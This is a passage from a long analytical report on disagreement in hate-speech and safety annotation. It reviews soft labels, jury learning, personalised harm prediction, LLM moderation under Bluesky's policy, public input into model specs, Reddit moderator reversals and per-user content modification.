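More context would not have resolved every disagreement. In interviews with seven of the annotators, one trans person said the f-slur was not theirs to reclaim and belonged more to gay men. By that account, a trans author who uses the word is an outsider, although the study counts all LGBTQ people as one group. Others said their view of a word had changed when they moved country, went to college or made new friends.

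Only 21 people completed the study's task, six for each of two slurs and nine for the third, and the paper is inconsistent about which slur had nine. The team recruited participants through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers and gave them no training. Chance and colleagues do not claim that the results generalise, and they say that their analysis of what made verdicts change did not reach statistical significance. The sample is too small to show how Black Americans or gay men as a whole would vote, but it can show that a shared identity does not guarantee a shared answer, since even a fairly uniform group of AI researchers disagreed.

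### Letting affected communities decide

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from the communities a post discusses should review it, and many hate speech researchers would agree. One argument is that members know more about what the words mean and what effect they have. A separate argument is that members have to live with the consequences, so they have the better claim to decide.

The argument from knowledge has some support. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked their annotators to predict what would offend people of other parties. Democrats and independents largely agreed about what Republicans would find offensive, but they were largely wrong. A panel of outsiders can therefore look reliable while misjudging the group it is trying to protect. But the argument works best when members know a fact that outsiders don't, and the low agreement on reclaimed slurs suggests that for many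 posts there is no such fact. Chance and colleagues had no annotators from outside the groups, so their study doesn't show whether members judge these posts better than outsiders would.

Low agreement is less of a problem for the argument from consequences. Voters disagree about taxes, but few people would call that a reason to let another country set them. Low agreement does rule out a version of the proposal in which a developer hires only two or three members of a group and treats their labels as the group's opinion.

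Suppose that 40% of a community would remove a certain post. If a developer asks three members at random and follows the majority, the post will go 35% of the time:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

If 40% of a community would remove a post, a majority of three randomly chosen members would remove it about 35% of the time, while a majority of 101 would do so only about 2% of the time. With three people, the outcome depends heavily on who happened to be asked. It also depends on the voting rule. If one objection out of three is enough, the post is removed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and if all three must object, 6% of the time (0.4³). A developer who hands the decision to a community therefore still has a large influence on it by choosing the rule.

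A larger panel also means more people reading abuse aimed at themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues think this work requires proper pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and the freedom to refuse. Reading abuse could also make the labels less consistent, if annotators' standards shift as they read more posts. Munzert and colleagues found that people who had just judged a series of hateful posts became less tolerant of extreme opinions, but also somewhat desensitised.

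## Training systems to predict disagreement

One sentence in the audit tells readers to turn off their antivirus software after downloading a pirated program. Suppose six out of ten people would remove the sentence, and all ten would remove a death threat. A majority vote labels both "remove", so a classifier trained on such labels learns to treat a close call and an obvious case alike.

### Soft labels

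A soft label keeps the votes as shares, here 0.6 for "remove" and 0.4 for "keep". Classifiers can learn from such labels without any redesign, because they already output a probability for each answer. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c

Here p_c is the share of people who chose answer c, q_c is the probability that the classifier gives that answer, and Σ means adding up the results for all the answers. If q is the classifier's probability of "remove", the loss for the antivirus sentence is

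−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

A majority label replaces 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which leaves −log q. With natural logarithms, the two losses compare as follows:

| Classifier's probability of "remove" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

Loss on the soft label is lowest when the classifier's prediction matches the human split, while loss on the majority label keeps falling as the classifier grows more certain of "remove". Both labels favour "remove", but the classifier learns that the case is close only if it is trained on the soft label.

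*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that a developer can get the same average effect as a soft label by drawing one person's vote at random on each pass through the data. A vote to remove pushes the classifier's output by q − 1, and a vote to keep pushes it by q. Over many passes, the average push is 0.6(q − 1) + 0.4q = q − 0.6, the same as with the soft label. Using single votes makes training noisier, most of all where people disagree.

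*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on soft labels with classifiers trained on majority labels. The three tasks were classifying ambiguous photographs, rating politeness, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence task from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no clear difference to accuracy on the other two. They also brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to the human votes on all three tasks. The paper reports an average reduction of 32% in this gap, but that figure matches only the photograph task. The reductions were 13% for sentences and 16% for politeness, so the average is about 20%.

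None of those tasks involves harmful text. Muhumuza and colleagues found a smaller benefit on HateXplain, where three workers labelled each post. On posts that split workers between hate and offence, soft labels lowered the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers from 71% to 65%. Accuracy didn't improve, which is unsurprising because a classifier that perfectly reproduces a two-to-one vote still picks the majority's answer.

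The team also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. Confidence in those wrong answers fell to 50%, but accuracy on disputed posts also fell, from 58% to 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may obscure the minority views that the separate outputs had learned.

Three votes are also too few for a good soft label. If 60% of the public would remove a text, three people chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the label will then show no disagreement.

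### Correcting test scores for disagreement

At least four of the ten people will disagree with any decision a classifier makes about the antivirus sentence. A standard test doesn't show this because it compares the classifier only with the majority label. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead compares each decision with the opinions of individual annotators.

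They first had to allow for people who contradict themselves. Their main dataset, from Jigsaw, has 1.8 million comments, and about 100,000 of its ratings come from annotators who saw the same comment again. Suppose an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability f. Two answers to the same comment will then differ with probability r:

r = 2f(1 − f)

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, r was 0.291, so f is about 0.18. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the method estimates that 54% of the votes are settled opinions that it is toxic, 28% are settled opinions that it is not, and 18% are slips or passing changes of mind. Discarding the slips and passing changes of mind leaves a split of about 66 to 34, which shows more agreement than the raw split of 60 to 40.

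The researchers then recalculated ROC AUC, a common metric that gives the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The best published model for this dataset had scored 0.95. Measured against individuals' settled opinions, even a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's answer would score only 0.73, or 0.81 with another method of estimating the slips. A real model, based on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

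Even a classifier that perfectly predicted the majority's view would do badly at detecting toxicity. It would catch only 49% of individual judgments that a comment is toxic, because the rest come from people whom the majority outvoted. Correcting for disagreement makes much less difference on tasks where people mostly agree. A perfect majority predictor would still be 91% accurate at naming objects in photographs and 99.7% accurate at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

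The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the published model earned 0.95 with graded scores, while the hypothetical classifier answers only yes or no. A classifier could beat 0.73 by giving middling scores to comments that 40% of people find toxic, which would rank them above comments that nobody minds. Gordon and colleagues rightly argue that a platform must eventually make one decision about each comment, but their figure is best taken as a limit on those decisions, not on how well a classifier can rank comments.

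### Jury learning

If every decision overrules somebody, a developer has to choose whom. In ordinary training the dataset makes that choice by default. According to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), moderators often rely on datasets they did not collect, so they rarely choose whose opinions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a method that makes the choice explicit. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people from a pool of 17,280. It works in four steps:

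1. A trained network predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. Like a film recommendation service, it combines what it has learned about the text, the individual and the groups to which the individual belongs.
2. The developer sets the composition of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men, using any characteristics that the dataset records.
3. The software draws 100 juries at random that fit this composition.
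4. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. If the median is 1 ("slightly toxic") or more, the verdict is "toxic".

An invented example shows how much the composition can matter. Suppose the network predicts that lesbian annotators would give the drag-queen review an average rating of 0.4 and that other annotators would give it 1.3. With two lesbian jurors out of twelve, the verdict is "toxic":

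(2 × 0.4 + 10 × 1.3) / 12 = 1.15

With six, it is "not toxic":

(6 × 0.4 + 6 × 1.3) / 12 = 0.85

The software can also search for the smallest change in a jury's makeup that reverses its verdict. Here, the first jury would need three more lesbian members, which would bring the total to five and the average to 0.93.

Individuals differ within each group, so the 100 juries will not all agree. Taking the median limits the influence of an outlying jury. If five juries with the second composition averaged 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 2.00, the verdict would be "toxic" based on the mean of 1.05, but not based on the median of 0.85. The software also reports how many juries dissented, so the developer can see when a verdict is fragile.

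To see what people would do with this choice, the researchers asked 18 moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to compose a jury for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries the researchers could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. On average, these juries changed 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed (46% of pairs) than about the rest (37%).

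The moderators' choices probably don't explain all of the 14% of verdicts that changed. The juries used a different and more accurate model than the ordinary classifier, and the model alone might have changed some verdicts. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the dataset's population would have separated the two effects. The jurors' ratings also measure how toxic comments are, not whether they should be removed. Since people would allow most political comments that offend them, a platform that removed everything its jury called "slightly toxic" would probably be stricter than the jurors.

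### Predicting each person's ratings

In newer work, systems often predict individual opinions without combining them into a verdict. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, has one task for predicting how a group's votes will split and another for predicting each annotator's label. Predicting individual labels can also help predict the split. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, had language models predict individual labels from examples, then combined the predictions into competitive soft labels, which estimate the share of votes for each answer.

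PluriHarms, the set of 150 requests that 100 Americans rated for harm, provides a clear test of what personal predictions add. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about secretly favouring applicants from prestigious universities. Its average rating was 51 out of 100, but individual ratings ran from 0 to 100. A system that predicts 51 for everyone will be badly wrong about many raters.

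Li and colleagues, who created the benchmark, used 100 of the requests to adapt each system and the other 50 to test it. They gave most of the language models the 100 requests with either one person's ratings or the group's average ratings, then asked for predictions. The table combines their results with later ones from Shi and colleagues, and shows the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

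| System | Same prediction for everyone | Separate prediction for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.386 | – |
| WildGuard | 0.364 | – |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5 | 0.256 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.228 | 0.176 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.235 | 0.168 |
| SubJudge | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.206 | 0 |

The two specialised safety models did worst. WildGuard, a guardrail, barely beat random guessing when the researchers used its probabilities, and did worse than guessing (0.403) when they used its plain verdicts. This is partly because of the scoring. A plain verdict counts as 0 or 1, so it is off by 0.5 when the rating is 0.5, whereas a random number between 0 and 1 is off by only 0.25 on average. WildGuard's verdicts are a poor guide to what people think of borderline requests, though it may still be good at detecting clear harm.

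SafetyAnalyst lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a request and weighs them. Adjusting the weights to each person reduced its error from 0.361 to 0.311. The general-purpose models improved more with personal ratings. GPT-5's personal predictions had an error below 0.206, the lowest possible for a system that predicts the same rating for everyone.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's judgments more accurately when it used their ratings directly (error 0.196) than when it first summarised the ratings as a list of values and predicted from the list (error 0.233). A summary such as "cares about privacy" evidently loses much of what makes one person's judgments different from another's.

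SubJudge, the September 2026 system from Shi and colleagues, learns from comparisons. Five language models compare two requests from one person's perspective, or one request from two people's perspectives, and vote on which case would seem more harmful. Elo ratings, also used for chess players, turn the votes into a ranking, which a fairly small model learns to reproduce. SubJudge's lead over Kimi K3 is well within the margin of error, so its main advantage is speed. It scores a request in half a second, while the model it is based on takes over two minutes when allowed to reason at length. A guardrail has to check every message, so that difference could determine whether personalising it is practical for a company.

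Collecting the ratings is a bigger obstacle. The language models in Li and colleagues' test needed 100 ratings from each person to achieve the errors shown in the table. Participants typically spent 65 minutes on the study, which included 150 ratings and several questionnaires, and few chatbot users would do anything similar. A company could infer users' views from their behaviour, but the benchmark doesn't show how well that would work.

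### Individuals and stereotypes

A system that predicts a person's opinion from their race or gender treats that person as a typical member of a group. Li and colleagues warn that people could misuse findings like theirs to profile or stereotype individuals. The predictions would also often be wrong, since even members of the same community disagree about reclaimed slurs.

Gordon and colleagues answer that their network models individuals, and their results support this. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of their network given only the groups each person belonged to, and to 0.61 for the full network, which also learned from each person's past ratings. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding information about the individual. The full network's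 error also differed less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the ordinary classifier.

The developer still fills the seats by group. Reserving four seats for Black women makes sense only if their views tend to differ from other people's or if they have a special claim to be heard. Gordon and colleagues' interface shows where each juror's ratings fall within the group, which at least makes it harder to mistake one member's views for the whole group's.

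*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts annotators' labels without using demographics. The researchers listed 483 concepts that might matter to safety, such as "ammunition", and used software to mark which ones appear in each text. For each annotator, they then fitted a simple model that assumes a text is safe unless certain concepts appear. This gives a readable list of what that person seems to treat as unsafe. In tests with language models acting as annotators, these lists predicted more than 80% of labels correctly.

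Such lists can help a developer work out why two people disagree. One may have misunderstood the task and need better training. The policy may be unclear, for example if it bans "offensive language" with no rule on whether a teacher may quote it. Or the two may hold different values, which neither training nor clearer wording will change. But the concepts record only what a text mentions, so an annotator who objects to "dyke" as an insult but accepts it in the drag-queen review could look inconsistent.

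Predicting individuals' ratings also requires more data per person than most datasets contain. In Gordon and colleagues' dataset, most people rated only 20 comments. The network fills the gaps using ratings from people who seem similar, so it can wrongly assign someone with unusual views to the nearest common type. This risk is greatest for small groups, such as Hispanic conservative men, who made up only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the test data. Averaging the predictions for twelve jurors cancels out random errors, but not an error the network makes about a whole group.

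More ratings per person would reduce these errors but make the data more sensitive. A dataset that links someone's sexual orientation and politics to hundreds of their moral judgments could seriously harm them if it leaked. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators of this risk and using techniques that make individuals harder to identify.

### From a prediction to a decision

The rule for weighing the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it requires the probability that the text does harm. Knowing that 60% of people would remove the antivirus sentence therefore doesn't settle whether to remove it. The vote share can differ from the probability of harm, because people might dislike something harmless or fail to notice a real danger.

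Who is in the minority also matters. If 40% of people call a comment toxic and they include nearly everyone it insults, a developer has more reason to act than if the same 40% were spread evenly across the public. Jury learning can distinguish these cases, which a soft label can't, but the developer must then decide how many seats each group deserves. The ratings don't determine that number, and it can change the verdict, as three seats did in the drag-queen example.

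A company could try several jury compositions, keep the one that gives the verdict it wants and blame the jurors for the result. Gordon and colleagues accept this risk. They hold the company responsible for its classifier's decisions, and they want companies to publish their juries' composition and let outsiders test alternatives. Publishing the composition would let outsiders spot a strange jury, but people could still disagree in good faith about who should be on it.

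Calling these panels juries may also give them undeserved authority, because jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The network predicts the rating an annotator would give after a quick look at a comment, and averaging twelve such ratings does not produce a considered judgment.

### One training set for everyone

A guardrail using a system like SubJudge could block a crude joke for someone who hates such jokes and allow it for someone who doesn't. This suits offence, because the person who sees the joke is the one who would suffer, but it is a poor way to handle harm to other people. A user who enjoys jokes that demean disabled people can't consent on behalf of disabled people, and a user's belief that bomb instructions are harmless is not a reason to provide them.

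A pretraining filter can't treat users differently, because everyone who uses the model depends on the same training data. The antivirus sentence is either in that data or not, and either choice overrules at least 40% of the people in the example. A developer who could accurately predict every annotator's opinion would know whom the decision overrules, but still couldn't satisfy them all.

When people disagree about whether to remove a type of text, a developer can sometimes reflect the split in how many of those texts it deletes. If 60% of people would remove a certain kind of escort advertisement, the developer could delete 60% of such advertisements at random and keep the rest. This doesn't work for a text with no substitute, which would have a 60% chance of being deleted.

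The developer could also keep disputed text in the training data and use personalised guardrails to handle the disagreement. This approach is easier to reverse, but it offers no protection once a company publishes the model's weights. It also does little for people who object to what the model learns rather than to what a particular user sees. A stereotype absorbed in training may affect how the model ranks job applicants, even if a guardrail blocks every sentence that states it openly.

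## Written policies, public input and human review

A developer who can predict how people would vote on a text still needs a rule for acting on the vote. Large platforms write long policies. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,400 in X's and 26,300 in Meta's. A human moderator can hardly keep all of that in mind while judging a post, but a language model can process the whole policy every time. The developer puts the policy and the post in the model's prompt and asks for a label. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy, whereas a toxicity classifier would need new labels and more training.

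### Bluesky's policy in a prompt

Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 4,000 Bluesky posts. The sample included moderated posts, random posts, posts from verified organisations, and 1,000 posts that closely resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had left alone. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe, along with 34.6% of the similar posts that Bluesky had left alone.

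Their kappa was 0.813, compared with 0.46 for the two annotators in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues. The written categories probably helped, and so did the choice of posts, which included many obvious cases of both kinds.

The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into definitions of the labels (242 words), the principles behind them (1,574 words) and detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software assigns six of the nine main labels. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers had. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 scores by up to 25%, while adding the principles helped less consistently.

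The table shows how three models did on the random posts with the full policy, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Flags that were correct | Unsafe posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues stress that the best model nearly tripled Bluesky's score, but the comparison rests on about two dozen unsafe posts. Bluesky's system caught about three of them and flagged no harmless posts, while Gemini caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 13 harmless posts. Bluesky's users wrote 1.14 billion posts in the ten months the team recorded, so at that rate Gemini would have flagged roughly 15 million harmless ones. A platform could reasonably prefer to miss more unsafe posts in order to avoid that many false flags.

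Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost at most $49, or just over a cent each. At that rate, the ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma 4, which a platform can run on its own computers, processed about 49 posts with images a minute.

### Past decisions in place of rules

A platform could show a model earlier moderation decisions instead of the written policy and let it work out the pattern. Majumdar and colleagues gave each model ten moderated posts for every label and ten safe ones. When they chose the most typical posts for each label, Gemini scored 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy.

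Choosing the most similar past posts as examples worked much worse, because the models then flagged too many posts, often as "rude". This is surprising, since lawyers also look for the closest precedent. It probably happened because nearly all the examples were violations, so a borderline post appeared beside dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had acted on and only ten that it hadn't.

Including examples also made the models slower or more expensive to run. Gemma ran more than six times slower with them, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much. For GPT-5.6, the paper gives the increase as about three times in one place and 32 times in another. The examples can also reproduce the platform's mistakes, and the researchers thought that about a sixth of Bluesky's labels were wrong.

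Even a detailed policy can be read in different ways. Gemma and another model, Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label, but when they differed, they also cited different rules. For example, Gemma labeled a post that insulted Christ in crude sexual terms as intolerance because it attacked Christians, while Qwen labeled it as rude because of the language. Two of the researchers then judged which decision was better where the models disagreed. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27), so Bluesky's policy was clear enough for the easy cases but left people divided over many of the hard ones.

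Guardrail models adapted poorly to Bluesky's rules. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a guardrail model designed to work with any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts.

### Definitions and reclaimed slurs

More detailed rules may not solve the problem raised by the drag-queen review, because a model applying a policy that allows reclaimed slurs still has to recognise them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on this task, four built for moderation and four for general use. They used the 300 posts from the earlier study by Chance and colleagues and compared each model's answer ("reclaimed" or "derogatory") with the majority view of annotators from the group the slur targets.

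Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where almost every model did worse than chance. As a group, models built for moderation did no better than the others. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not posts like these, but platforms do reuse such tools for other purposes.

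The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't include this assumption. When the author is unknown, it may be reasonable for a model to classify the n-word as derogatory. The majority view is also an unreliable standard, since the annotators often disagreed. The general-purpose models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

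Chance and Chang then tried a fuller prompt that defined both uses. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service moved closer to the annotators, while Llama 3 and WildChat moved further away. The fuller prompt also told the models to assume that the author was a group member and to act as experts in sociolinguistics, so the definitions may not have caused these changes.

For ShieldGemma, the researchers made a simpler change, adding a line to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for spotting reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the added line lowered the average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned to both kinds of use, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that it was no better at telling them apart, although the larger fall for reclaimed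 uses could reflect a slight improvement.

The F1 score can't settle this, because it rewards leniency here. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. A system that never flagged anything would catch all of them and be right 59% of the time:

F1 = (2 × 0.59 × 1) / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

So a system that did no moderation at all would have beaten ShieldGemma's improved score.

The models' explanations are no better as evidence of understanding. After the researchers added definitions to the prompt, the models repeated the definitions' wording whichever answer they gave. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A moderator reading such an explanation might wrongly think the model had weighed the definition.

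Chance and Chang suggest that human reviewers handle cases that depend on who is speaking, and that the affected communities help write the policy. Reviewers would still need to know something about the speaker.

### Inferring the rules an annotator applies

People who label data under a written policy interpret it in their own ways. Asking them to explain each label takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each person's rules from the labels alone, using lists of concepts that seem to make the person call a text unsafe.

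The researchers first tested the method on two copies of GPT-4o acting as annotators, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The rules inferred for the first copy relied on whether content involved drugs, and those for the second relied on whether it involved weapons. Comparing the two lists revealed the difference.

They then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They looked for rules in each person's list that were missing from a similar list fitted to experts' labels. Some people had misunderstood the task, which was to rate only the chatbot's answer, and had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the chatbot answered safely.

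Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had rated such answers safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat these cases as gaps in the policy, because the instructions were unclear about whether changing the subject was good enough.

A third kind of disagreement may reflect different values. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to call this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with no more than a high school education tended to accept it. The researchers warn against using such group differences to predict what an individual thinks.

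The method produces a rule such as "unsafe if the chatbot changes the subject", and a person then has to decide whether the rule reflects a mistake, a vague policy or a different value. The last two are hard to separate because clarifying a vague policy requires choosing between values. The researchers acknowledge that they can show what annotators disagree about but not why.

The inferred rules are also only approximate. The paper's headline accuracy is above 80%, but for individual language models acting as annotators it ranged from 71% to 83% and was usually below 80%. In one test, the rules flagged only 47% of the texts the annotator had called unsafe. The method needs no extra work from annotators, but it needs many labels from each one. With 350 labels per person and a long list of concepts, some of the inferred rules will probably be coincidences.

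### Who writes the rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a reference point that outsiders can use to criticise the company's approach and help improve it. Early in 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had influenced some of the Model Spec's wording.

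OpenAI later ran a more detailed exercise, which it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. Participants did not have to read the Spec. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with theirs.

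They matched about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Filters and guardrails also handle several of these lower-agreement subjects, so the overall figure probably overstates how much the public would agree with a removal policy.

The 80% agreement rate should also be compared with chance. If it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would match half the time, and correcting for chance as kappa does would reduce it to 0.6. The rate also measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that it had trained that model partly on human preferences, so the model may have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

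OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed a preference that the automated method missed, which was that participants wanted a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one researcher could not read responses from a million people.

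OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidance on political content. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary, lists two proposals that OpenAI rejected, one about political content tailored to particular people and one about erotica for adults.

One argument for that caution is that participants judged single answers, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored political message might still object to a million of them. But OpenAI never asked participants to consider such trade-offs. It let the public suggest changes, made every decision itself, and didn't check the final wording with participants.

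An earlier experiment used public input more directly. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the resulting principles. That model showed less social bias than one trained on a developer's own principles. Neither these researchers nor OpenAI asked people what a developer should delete from training data.

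Companies have since moved towards broader principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its model, Claude, should behave in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values, including minimising harm and respecting human agency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment for situations that no instruction covers.

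This seems at odds with the Bluesky study, where detailed rules improved moderation more reliably than principles did. But those models had to reproduce one platform's labels, for which exact exceptions are useful. A chatbot gets requests that no list of exceptions could anticipate. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, whereas Bluesky's policy appeared only in a prompt. For a guardrail, the Bluesky result is probably the better guide. Outsiders can also check a decision more easily against a detailed rule than against a value such as care.

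### Human review on Reddit

Since no policy settles every case, a platform needs some way to correct its decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines how volunteer moderators do this on Reddit. Its data run up to November 2022 and cover 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 communities, many of them political, that publish their moderation records. The study counts a case as disputed if two or more moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it.

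About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case. That probably overstates real disagreement, because moderators sometimes remove a whole thread and later restore it. Nearly 40% of the comments were in the records only because their thread was under review. Among cases with a stated reason, trolling, harassment and hate speech were more common in disputed cases than undisputed ones. Breaches of formatting rules were rarely disputed.

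Many disputes began with a bot. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it had removed the comment 95% of the time, and a human usually restored it. Some of these bots used crude blocklists. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched an entry in its filter for transgender topics. The paper's figures for the bots' overall share are inconsistent. Bots took part in 46% of the disputed actions, yet the paper reports that 87% of disputed sequences started with a bot and ended with a human.

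None of this shows how often bots are wrong. If a bot removes a comment and nobody checks, the study counts the case as undisputed. The communities with the fewest human moderators could therefore appear to have the most accurate bots.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It may also reflect rank, since a newcomer could be reluctant to overrule a senior moderator. The study treats the last decision as correct, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

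The team also asked six language models to decide 24,000 of the cases, using each community's description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on cases where humans had disagreed. Guessing would score about 0.50. The researchers doubt that better models would help much, but that seems premature. The models saw only single comments, whereas a moderator can read the whole thread and look up the author's other posts, so a fairer test would give the models the same context.

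Alipour and colleagues studied moderators overruling one another, not formal appeals by users. Still, the logs show that an appeal system for guardrails would need somebody to notice the mistake and a second person with the time and authority to reverse it. A chatbot user can notice a mistaken refusal, but an appeal might require a stranger to read a private conversation.

Deletions from training data are harder to appeal, because the writer of a deleted page never learns about it. Staff can't review every deletion either. One person spending ten seconds on each sentence would need about 200 hours to check those that the four filters flagged in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues. Checking every page of Common Crawl at the same rate would take nearly 500 million hours. A developer can still have people check a random sample of deletions, then change the filter if the reviewers would have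 kept most of the sample.

### Changing content for each user

Sometimes a person wants to avoid one part of a post and keep the rest. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) describe a man recovering from binge eating whose friends post photographs from restaurants. Pictures of food set off his cravings, but if he blocks his friends, he loses touch with them. A general policy would not and should not ban such photographs.

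Researchers built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes how Reddit posts appear to one user without changing them for anyone else. The user describes in ordinary words what they want to avoid. A language model checks each post against that description and predicts which changes would work best. The software can rewrite text, blur or cover part of an image, replace an object, remove it and fill in the background, or redraw the scene as a painting. It usually tries the three most promising changes, and a model scores the results on how natural they look, how much meaning they preserve, how safe this user is likely to feel and whether they trivialise something serious. The user sees the highest-scoring version, with a label marking it as modified by the software, and can click to see the original.

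In one-hour trials with 15 people, participants said they felt more in control. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts. They preferred the software's top-ranked version to one of the next four about 63% of the time for images and 79% for text; chance would give 50%.

Participants' reasons were more informative than the percentages. One participant preferred a vaccination poster with the needle removed, because the position of the hands still made the scene clear. Another became more curious about text when it was blurred. People who wanted to follow a news story accepted a painted version of a distressing photograph, but they often wanted material they didn't care about hidden completely.

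The evidence is limited because some participants saw nothing that matched their filters during the hour, and nobody used the software long enough to show whether it helps or encourages unhealthy avoidance. In the researchers' own checks, about 89% of sampled image edits worked. In about 7% of altered images, the software hid something the user hadn't asked it to hide. Each batch of 25 posts needed between 50 and 250 calls to outside AI models, and the first batch took 5 to 15 seconds.

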